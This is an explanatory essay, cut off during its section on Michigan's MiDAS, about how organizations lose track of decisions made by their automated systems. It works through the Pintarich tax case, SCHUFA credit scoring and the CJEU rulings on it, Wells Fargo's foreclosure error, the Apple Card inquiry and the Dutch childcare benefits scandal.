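# When organizations lose track of the decisions their automated systems make

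## What it means for an organization to know its automated decisions

Banks, welfare agencies, online platforms and armed forces use software to make decisions their staff once made, such as who gets a loan, whose benefit stops, which post is removed and which building goes on a target list. They usually hand over these decisions in small steps, across many years and several departments. Some later find they cannot say which decisions their software makes, by what rule, or who approved the arrangement. Scholars of public administration, law and philosophy have studied parts of this problem under different names. The problem can arise without advanced AI, and in one Australian tax dispute a form letter caused it.

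In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke with both men and typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The office agreed, in the letter sent on 8 December, to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a sum that included estimated interest. A bank lent Pintarich the money based on the letter, and he paid. In 2016 the office decided to waive only a very small part of the interest. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the officer had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around". The trade publication Accountants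 Daily reported that the system did not let the officer change the text or the interest calculation.

### Scores, thresholds and rules

Suppose an agency pays housing benefit to 10,000 households, and its software gives every claim a number from 0 to 100 that estimates the chance it contains an error. This number is a risk score, which ranks people or cases by the estimated chance of some outcome, such as fraud or default. The score alone doesn't change how a claim is handled. The agency treats claims that score 85 or more differently from the rest, so 85 is the threshold, the score at which a system or its users switch from one treatment to another. The treatment depends on business rules, which are coded instructions that specify what happens under given conditions. One rule might be to hold the payment and ask for documents if the score is 85 or more. Another might be to close the claim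 if no documents arrive within 14 days.

Discretion is a legal term for a choice between outcomes that the law leaves to a decision-maker, who is then expected to consider it. If the housing statute provides that an officer *may* close a claim when documents are missing, the officer has to think about whether to close each particular claim. The second business rule closes every such claim. Human review is a person's check of a system's output, before or after it takes effect. The timing matters because a review afterwards often happens only if the claimant complains.

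An automated decision is one in which software determines the outcome for a person or a target, or in which people almost always accept the software's output unchanged. Calling the second kind automated needs some justification, because a person officially makes the decision.

### When advice becomes a decision

By the early 1980s, officers in the Dutch student grants department were still formally responsible for every application. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. An organization chart from those years would have shown officers making decisions with advice from a computer. Whether the chart was right depended on the officers' habits, not on the software. The same program with the same output gives advice in an office where staff read the file and reject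 a fifth of its proposals, but makes the decisions if staff reject none.

The override rate, the share of outputs that human reviewers change, is an obvious but imperfect measure of this. A rate near zero can mean that reviewers have stopped looking because they trust the machine too much, which researchers call automation bias, or that they look hard and the system is right. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on a file or whether they catch planted errors. The definition above counts both situations as automated decisions, which seems the safer way to err because the software's output settles what happens to people in both. The EU's highest court reasoned along similar lines when it ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision.

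### From case officers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, saw the button as part of a longer change. In the department's early decades, its officers knew many of the students. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and could award a girl less because she could sew her own clothes. The political scientist Michael Lipsky had called officials like these street-level bureaucrats, meaning those who deal directly with citizens and whose everyday choices in effect become the policy.

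Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But to automate one step, the department had to standardize the step before it, which it could then automate too. A 1986 statute specified the assessment in such detail that clerks only typed in forms, and the computer decided and printed the result. Ten years later, applicants were beginning to enter their own data. Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the last a system-level bureaucracy. They distinguish the three stages roughly as follows.

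| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Support | Lead | Decide |
| Human part in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in single cases | Ample | Little | None |

Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each weigh the circumstances of a Dutch speeding offence. After that, a camera photographed the number plate, a central agency sent out a fixed fine, and no one looked at the case unless the driver appealed. Prosecutors had been able to reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not permit this.

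In this account, discretion moves to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees, because they have to settle what its vague terms mean. The designers of the student finance system coded the rules on travel expenses according to one reading of the law, and an administrative court rejected that reading. A designer's misreading affects every case the rule applies to, rather than only the cases one officer handles.

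Bovens and Zouridis also see benefits in automation, such as preventing an individual officer's prejudices from affecting a grant. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems supported the whole task. In the same research, errors were most common when a system supported only part of the task and civil servants relied on it too heavily, so the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three. Their evidence comes from two Dutch agencies that apply if-then laws to large numbers of routine cases, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

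Bovens and Zouridis called the change "insidious". Politicians and administrators approved the new systems and the amendments to the regulations, but never explicitly debated whether they wanted the result. Among other things, Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies put their decision trees and checklists online, an early version of the algorithm registers that some governments now publish.

### What the law counts as a decision

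The law may not draw a firm line between what an official decides and what a machine does. In Pintarich's case, two of the three appeal judges held that the tax office had made no decision about the interest in December 2014. They reasoned that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act, and that the officer had reached no conclusion. They accepted that this might seem unfair to Pintarich and thought such situations would be rare.

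Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that such cases would stay rare. Several Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and a few statutes, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, expressly let a computer program decide on an agency's behalf. Kerr thought an agency should not be able to disown what looks to outsiders like its decision merely because the official had something else in mind. On 17 October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Tax Institute, 2018). *Deliberation and automation*, a law article that uses the case as its example, argues for a flexible and modern reading of the word "decision".

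The majority did not rule out decisions made by software, and they acknowledged that their test might not suit every issue. Taken literally, though, the test oddly implies that the less an official thinks about a case, the less the agency has decided.

No Dutch statute defines an automated administrative decision. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, find no unambiguous definition among the authorities that make such decisions either, although policy documents offer many candidates. The General Administrative Law Act defines a decision as a written decision by an administrative authority that contains a legal act under public law. This definition covers both human and automated decisions, but not an authority's choice to use an algorithm. A citizen who disputes a single automated outcome therefore goes to an administrative court, while one who objects to the use of the system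 has to go to a civil court. Because Dutch law has no category for counting automated decisions, two agencies could count the same system differently in good faith.

### Four questions

Whatever the law calls these outcomes, an organization can ask itself whether it knows that the system is making decisions, by what rule, on whose authority, and with what results.

The rule includes the score, the threshold, the business rules and even the wording of a template. To account for the rule, an organization needs traceability, the ability to follow a decision back to the code, policy and law that produced it. Authority covers both the legal power to decide and who agreed that software should use that power. Results cover how many people lost a benefit, how many of them should not have, and what happened to them afterward.

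An organization has no mind, so "knowing" an automated decision here means that someone responsible can retrieve information about it in time to act. It is not enough that a programmer remembers the rule but can't change it and tells nobody who can, or that lawyers find a file for a trial three years later. The time available may be a few weeks when a household will miss its rent, or minutes when an armed force is about to strike.

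By this standard, the officer who handled Pintarich's file had a wrong answer or no answer to all four questions on the day the letter went out. He believed he was confirming a payment plan. Nobody could later show the court which templates he had chosen or what their terms were. He thought a waiver above $75,000 needed a more senior officer's approval, but he had the legal power to waive the whole sum. He never saw the letter, which a bank then relied on to lend money.

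Knowledge in this sense is narrower than accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on a definition by Bovens, in which an accountable actor owes an explanation to a forum, such as an oversight committee, and may face sanctions. An organization must know what its software does to explain it properly, but it can have exact knowledge without explaining it to anyone.

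### Opaque models and lost rules

Losing track of automated decisions is a different problem from opacity, which is the focus of much of the worry about algorithms. A complex model, such as a large neural network, can produce scores that its own builders cannot explain. Either problem can occur without the other. A bank might fully understand a ten-line scorecard but be unaware that a subsidiary has begun to set credit limits with it. Another bank might run a neural network that nobody can interpret and still know which decisions depend on it, what threshold applies, who approved it and how many applicants it turns away. This second bank can only partly answer the question about the rule, because it can state its threshold but cannot explain why a given applicant fell below it. It can still answer the other three questions.

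Plain rules deserve at least as much attention as complex models, because organizations use them to make many of their automated decisions. Verboeket and van den Brink report that the Dutch agencies that decide without a person in the loop are those with very large numbers of decisions to issue, such as the tax administration and the education service, and that they mainly use rule-based systems. An engineer could read one of these rules in a minute, but would first have to know that it existed and where to look. Techniques for explaining models don't help engineers find these rules.

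### Four teams and many hands

The hypothetical housing agency can lose track of its plain rules even if everyone who works there is competent. In this example, 400 claims a month score 85 or more, and 240 of those claimants send no documents in time.

- The data scientists know how the score works. They built it to help officers pick files to check.
- The engineers know that the software closes claims after 14 days, and take it that the policy staff wanted this.
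- The lawyers know that the statute requires an officer to consider each closure. They approved a tool that, on the description they received, only flags files.
- The appeals staff know that 30 people appealed last month and that 21 of them won. In their files the reason for closure is "documents missing", with no mention of a score.

Each team can answer one of the four questions correctly, and a manager who asked every team whether its own part was in order would hear "yes" from all four. But nobody knows that a score of 85 leads to 240 closures a month without the consideration the law requires, or that most people who appeal them win. Nobody knows anything about the 210 people who do not appeal.

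Philosophers call the moral side of such arrangements the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* in 1980. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson thought that the usual replies, which place responsibility on the hierarchy or on the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly.

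In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, naming it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others, as Cooper and colleagues (Nissenbaum among them) summarize them, are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting software firms own a product while denying liability for it. Software also distances people from the effects of their work. The engineer who coded the 14-day rule, for example, never meets a claimant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that software can obscure the causal connection between a person's actions and their eventual consequences.

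The problem of many hands is about blame, and people tend to raise it after harm has occurred. An organization can lose sight of its decisions long before that, or without any harm at all. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) connects the two problems. Thompson observes that when an organization has a defective design, knowledge of the defect and the power to fix it may have belonged to different people. He does not excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance, and he expects executives to foresee the kinds of mistake that their organization makes likely.

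His remedy is to name particular people to oversee the organization's structure, with a duty to change it or recommend changes, so that it will be clear whom to blame if they neglect that duty. He concedes that although the overseers should be independent of the people they watch, they will learn much of what they need to know through friendships with colleagues inside the organization.

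## Credit scoring: SCHUFA, Wells Fargo and the Apple Card

In consumer credit, the people who know how a score works often work for a different company from the people who act on it. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells businesses estimates of how likely a consumer is to pay. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman whom court papers call OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase some entries she considered wrong.

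SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in case C-634/21. SCHUFA treated the factors in the calculation and their weights as trade secrets, and said that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the actual decisions. Nathan Genicot reports in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that her score was 85.96%.

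SCHUFA put OQ in a group of people with similar characteristics, on the assumption that she would behave as they had. Taken at face value, her score meant that about 86 in 100 such people paid what they owed. SCHUFA sent its assessment to the lender, which turned her down. Genicot notes that many lenders automatically refuse anyone whose score is below a certain threshold. The agency then knows the factors and weights while the lender knows the threshold, so neither can explain the whole refusal to the applicant on its own.

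### Why the Court called the score a decision

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

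Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The CJEU reads this as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes the right. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15, a company that makes such decisions must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

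The ban applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Under the regulation's preamble, a decision "may include a measure", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court held that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so the Court readily found the second condition met. It applied this condition to the making of the score and did not ask whether a bank employee looked at the number afterwards.

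For the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. The Court concluded that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

The Court also thought that, in practice, counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in legal protection and make Article 22 easy to circumvent. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to give her one but could not, since a bank generally doesn't have the information.

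In Pintarich's tax case, the Australian majority held that there was no decision because the official had not gone through a mental process to reach one. The CJEU looked instead at what happened to the applicant. SCHUFA's statement that its clients decided correctly described who made the contracts, but poorly described what determined the outcome.

The ruling rests on less evidence than its wording may suggest. It relies on the Wiesbaden court's general finding and gives no figures on how many applicants banks refused at which scores. The CJEU also left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. German law had a section on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, because it regulated how scores were used and not how they were created.

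### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

Suppose two banks buy the same SCHUFA score for the same applicant. One refuses everyone who scores below 90%. The other weighs the score against income and savings, and often lends to people who score 85%. Under the CJEU's test, the score is probably a decision at the first bank but not at the second.

Genicot objects in Verfassungsblog that, because an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, it would need to know in advance how each buyer will use the score. Employers and insurers use credit scores too, and their uses are hard to predict. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to US law as a possible model, since it requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses the scores.

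German courts then had to decide who must prove that a lender relied on the score. The appeal court in Nuremberg placed the burden on the consumer (OLG Nürnberg, *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025*, 2025). It also asked whether the contract mattered to the person's way of life, and whether the person could get the service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms. The appeal court in Bamberg took a similarly narrow view, holding that an agency's creating or sending a score was not enough for a claim against it (OLG Bamberg, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026).

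This burden is hard to meet because an applicant can't see how the bank made its decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased it on 21 October 2026, in four cases that private individuals brought against SCHUFA. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that SCHUFA owes a fuller explanation only if the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a contract. Claimants must in principle prove that it was, but at first they need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision followed soon afterwards. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Hesse (2026) observes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that outsiders could often hardly prove how much weight a company gave the score.

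The presumption helps applicants, but it substitutes for knowledge of how the lender used the score, and that knowledge may not exist in usable form. To rebut the presumption, SCHUFA would probably need evidence from the lender. A lender that never recorded how often its staff departed from the score would have little to provide.

### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU addressed the content of explanations on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her.

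The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data it used, and how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An agency that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The commentary describes this as a welcome first step but points out that consumers still have no right to get such information directly.

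Because the agency calculates the score and the lender decides on the loan, even a good explanation of the score is limited. An agency can tell an applicant that her score would have been 91% instead of 86% if she had one fewer open loan, but whether 91% would have got her the loan depends on the lender's threshold.

In 2023, SCHUFA sent one of the four claimants in the Federal Court of Justice cases a table of every score for him that it had sent to its clients in the previous twelve months (Pfitzer, 2026, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*). His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for inquiries by the same bank, and the letter did not explain the differences. The Federal Court of Justice held that such letters are insufficient if the claimants have a right to an explanation. It set aside the rulings of the Dresden appeal court, which had partly favored the claimants, and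 told that court to decide again whether they have this right and how much SCHUFA must add to the letters.

OQ had a clearer result. On 19 November 2025 the Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA had violated her right of access by failing to explain which factors and weights produced her 85.96% score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain the score properly. The ruling came more than seven years after her complaint, too late for an explanation to help with the loan.

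### SCHUFA's new score and the new German rule

SCHUFA has introduced a simpler score. It runs from 100 to 999 points, and consumers can calculate it themselves by adding up their points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA previously used more than 250 criteria, according to slides by Blasek (2025). SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent credit score and promises that people and companies will see the same number.

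SCHUFA's new score is meant to replace six industry-specific scores, but only about 25% of the companies that bought those scores use it so far, including eight of the 100 largest customers, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. It has set a transition period until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need approval from their supervisory authority. Until then, a person may check their new score and then apply to a bank that still uses an old one.

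People also can't learn why a criterion earns the points it does by adding up their points. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose ratings had fallen from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient", although their finances and payment habits had not changed. Complaints cannot show how common such drops are, but they suggest that even a score that is easy to recalculate can surprise the person it describes.

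German law on scoring has also changed. A 2024 bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. On 17 April 2026 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, adopted a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act together with a consumer credit law, according to a document of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had objected to an earlier draft because it completely banned the use of address and account data, which Bitkom said would endanger established fraud prevention methods. It also argued that the CJEU had ruled only on scores from outside agencies, so Germany had no need to extend the rules further.

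A lender that computes its own score has the factors, weights and threshold in one place, so it should find it easier to explain a refusal than a lender that relies on an outside score. Wells Fargo was in this position, yet it wrongly refused help to homeowners for years.

### Wells Fargo: one wrong input

When American homeowners fall behind on a mortgage, the lender can begin foreclosure, the legal process of taking and selling the home. It can also offer a loan modification, which changes the terms so that the borrower can keep paying, or a repayment plan for the missed amounts. Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to work out which customers qualified. *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures* (Reints, 2018) reports that the tool overstated attorneys' fees for accounts in foreclosure, and that the bank turned down customers who should have qualified.

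A hypothetical example shows how such an error can change an outcome. Suppose a tool offers a modification only if the borrower's total debt, including legal costs, is at most $200,000. A borrower owes $197,500, and the attorneys have charged $1,500. The total is $199,000, so she qualifies. If the tool instead assumes fees of $4,000, the total rises to $201,500 and she doesn't. Only the fee figure has changed, and the tool is still applying the rule the bank approved.

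The same error would make no difference to a borrower who owes $150,000 or $250,000, because it matters only for people close to the threshold. This may partly explain why the mistake lasted so long, since most of the tool's results would have been right and the wrong refusals would have looked like ordinary ones. Some of the affected customers had no decision to appeal, because the bank did not offer them help and never sent them a refusal.

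The bank failed to give about 870 customers a loan modification or repayment plan for which they qualified, and about 545 of them lost their homes. Some of those 545 might have lost their homes even if the tool had worked, because some borrowers fall behind again after a modification.

### Why the first count was too low

In August 2018, Wells Fargo estimated that the error had affected 625 customers, 400 of whom had lost their homes. In November it raised those figures to 870 and 545. The new total included customers affected by a second error, according to WFAE's *Miscalculation By Wells Fargo Costs Customers Their Homes*.

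| | First count | Revised count |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure period covered | 13 April 2010 to 2 October 2015 | 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018 |
| Customers wrongly denied or not offered help | 625 | 870 |
| Customers who lost their homes | 400 | 545 |

The August count covered accounts in foreclosure until 2 October 2015, when the bank corrected the first error. After that count, the bank expanded its internal review of the tool and found a related calculation error that had continued until it introduced new controls at the end of April 2018. The first count was too low because the bank had looked only for people harmed by the error it knew about and had not yet checked the tool for others.

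Wells Fargo corrected the first error in October 2015 but did not publish an estimate of the harm until August 2018, almost three years later. A correction that applies only to future cases does not help a family already in foreclosure. Someone also has to review the old cases, and by 2018 hundreds of the affected families had already lost their homes.

In August Wells Fargo set aside $8 million for compensation, an average of $12,800 for each of the 625 customers then known. It later raised the count to 870, which would lower the average to about $9,200 if the sum stayed the same. When it published the higher count, the bank had not said whether it would add money, and it warned that its continuing review might find more errors.

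So the bank knew it had such a tool, and a list of its models could have included it without revealing the problem. But the bank lacked an accurate account of the rule as the software applied it, and of the results. To its credit, it eventually found both through its own review, though it took eight years to correct the last known error.

### The Apple Card: a bank that could explain itself

In November 2019 Goldman Sachs seemed to be another lender that did not understand its own software. It had launched the Apple Card, a credit card, with Apple three months earlier. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm. A customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits. One of Apple's co-founders then reported that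 he, too, had received far better terms than his wife.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They looked for two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is the deliberate use of sex or another protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes for a protected group.

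They found no evidence of either. A regression analysis, which compares outcomes after accounting for differences between applicants, did not show any violations of fair lending law. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but the bank assessed each spouse separately. One spouse might have a mortgage and several cards in their own name, while the other had a single card.

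The regulator also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. The bank could do so every time, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. The decisions appeared consistent with its credit policy. Although Apple advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", Goldman Sachs was responsible for the credit policy and the lending decisions, so there was little doubt about who had authority.

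Goldman Sachs also knew something about the results of its decisions. It had a program to check whether its statistical model used prohibited characteristics or produced unequal outcomes. For a few months it reconsidered some applicants it would otherwise have refused, using their history of buying Apple devices. It stopped when it concluded that the extra data did not make its lending decisions more accurate.

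The investigation has limits as evidence. It covered one state and the period up to the first complaints, and it used data the bank supplied. An analysis that accounts for credit history cannot show whether that history reflects past discrimination, a problem the regulator discusses at length. Within days of the public complaints, Goldman Sachs re-examined the two couples' files and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The regulator does not explain these increases, which are a little hard to reconcile with the finding that the original decisions followed policy.

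Above all, Goldman Sachs did not explain its decisions to customers. Its service agent had no answer, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, a policy the bank dropped after the complaints. The regulator thought the bank had been unprepared for a complex model to produce surprising limits, and mentioned internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a particular date. Goldman Sachs could reconstruct each decision when a regulator asked, which SCHUFA's clients generally could not do, but customers needed an answer sooner.

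### The duty to give reasons

American lenders have a legal incentive to keep this kind of knowledge. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender that takes "adverse action" must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. Adverse action includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a limit. It does not include granting a lower limit than the applicant wanted, so Goldman Sachs did not have to explain the limits that caused the Apple Card dispute.

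*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), applies this duty to lenders that use complex algorithms. A lender must name the principal factors that its system actually scored, even if their connection to credit is not obvious, as with the age of an applicant's car. It may not just tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score, or tick the closest reason on a standard form if that was not the real one.

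In the circular, the bureau rejects the defense that a model is too complicated to understand. If a model prevents a lender from giving accurate reasons for its decisions, the lender may not use it in that way. The bureau accepts that some lenders may use separate techniques to explain a complex model's results afterward, but warns that these explanations are approximations. The lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

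The bureau's website still showed the circular in July 2026, with no notice of withdrawal. Withdrawing the circular would not remove the duty, which comes from the statute and the rules, because the circular only explains how they apply to newer technology.

The CJEU requires the agency to explain a score on which a lender draws strongly, because the lender usually cannot, whereas US law requires the lender to explain its own refusal. If the lender used an agency's score, US law also requires it to disclose that score and up to four or five factors that lowered it, but the lender must still give the specific reasons for the refusal. An American lender therefore cannot rely on its supplier alone to understand the rule behind its decisions. The European approach gives the applicant access to the calculation but can leave the lender's threshold unexplained.

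A duty to give reasons is most useful when a lender does not know its own rule, and less useful when an input is wrong. If Wells Fargo's tool had produced a refusal notice that gave excessive costs as the reason, the notice would have described the calculation correctly but misstated the borrower's situation. A borrower might have caught the error if the notice had stated the attorneys' fees and she had the attorneys' bill to compare them with.

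## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands and Michigan

Welfare claimants have only one agency to deal with, unlike borrowers, who can try another bank after a refusal. That agency can also demand back money it has already paid. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax administration and Michigan's unemployment agency used software to look for fraud, and both wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. The Dutch software selected applications for officials to check, while Michigan's could rule that a claimant had committed fraud, add a penalty and start collecting the money without an official's involvement.

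### How the Dutch model scored applications

The Dutch state reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to as much as 96% for low-income families. About 583,000 households receive this benefit. The tax administration's benefits department pays it in advance and works out the exact amount later, which makes the scheme vulnerable to abuse. In one notorious case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and collected the money.

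The department began using a risk classification model in 2013. Its director said the aim was to catch mistakes early, before they grew into large repayments. The Dutch data protection authority investigated the model and described its workings in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in 2020. The process went roughly like this:

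1. The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The training produced a scorecard, which listed several dozen indicators and the points for each. One indicator was the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
3. Every month the software applied the scorecard to all applications and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. The 100 with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check.
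5. The department could hold back payment on these and usually asked the parents for documents. If an official then approved the application, the department paid, including any arrears.

The department also described the fourth step slightly differently, saying that officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring of the rest.

The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score. The tax administration itself said that the official "does not know why the system selects a case". If officials had known that a high score came mainly from a long distance to the childcare centre, they could have checked the address and moved on. Instead, they had to look through the whole file for something wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked which information was incorrect or which document was missing often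 got no answer.

The reasons for a score were on the scorecard in a form that a person could read, but the department didn't show them to the officials who handled the files. Amnesty calls the model a black box, which it was for those officials.

### The nationality indicator

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, this indicator made a nine-point difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The department's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score, but never enough on its own to make it high. Foreigners living lawfully in the Netherlands can qualify for the benefit, but no indicator on the scorecards covered lawful residence. The authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data (Autoriteit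 Persoonsgegevens decision).

The department had trouble describing its own rule correctly. The authority received a tip about nationality in April 2017 and questioned the tax administration, which replied in July that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the department's director conceded that the administration's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The authority had a false description of the model for almost two years, whether the first reply was a mistake or an evasion.

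The department had also not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the authority could not verify the tax administration's statement that the indicator dated from 2013. Staff had separately searched the database for applicants' nationalities. The employee involved said he had deleted these searches to comply with privacy law, and only one result turned up, in an employee's own files.

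The department removed the indicator from the scorecard in October 2018 because training showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications, rather than for legal reasons.

### The harsh rules and the manual investigations

According to the tax administration, a high score led to a delay and a request for documents. The ruinous repayment claims came from what officials did next and the rules they applied. Amnesty bases its description of these rules partly on the report of a parliamentary inquiry, which concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice.

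The department could reclaim everything it had paid if a childcare contract was missing a signature, or if the parents paid their own share late or incompletely. Suppose childcare costs a family €15,000 a year and the state reimburses 96%, or €14,400, but the parents pay only €400 of the remaining €600. Under a proportionate rule, the department might reclaim a few hundred euros, but under its actual approach, it could reclaim the full €14,400. The poorest families tended to face the largest claims because they had received the most.

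An official who reviewed a file could also label the parent a fraudster, however minor the error. If such a parent had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the department assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The department used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. This rule did not involve machine learning, and it probably did more harm to the family in the example than the risk score did.

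Other parents came under suspicion through manual investigations. A special team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, looked for organized fraud, often at childcare providers. In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The tax authorities were also under pressure to reclaim money, because they had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself.

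Figures from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, allow a rough comparison of the risk model with CAF investigations, for which people made the selections by hand. In 2014, the odds of being selected by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for everyone else. For CAF investigations, they were 16.10 times as high.

The case numbers also make it very unlikely that the model selected most of the parents who came forward as victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent officials about 8,400 files in seven years, whereas 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021. The comparison is loose, since the monthly number may have varied and not everyone who came forward had necessarily been harmed. Amnesty does not blame all the damage on the model either.

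The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, but some had to wait years for the money.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the system in detail and calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", business rules arranged as a series of if-then steps.

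The process began when MiDAS found a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a worker had claimed. The agency caused some of these mismatches itself, because employers often reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging gave her $500 a week for the whole quarter. She then appeared to have worked during the eight weeks for which she had truthfully reported no wages.

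MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she had chosen electronic messages, or 14 if she used paper mail. Fraud depended on intent, which the program had no way to assess. If she missed the deadline, its logic trees treated her as having deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when she indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

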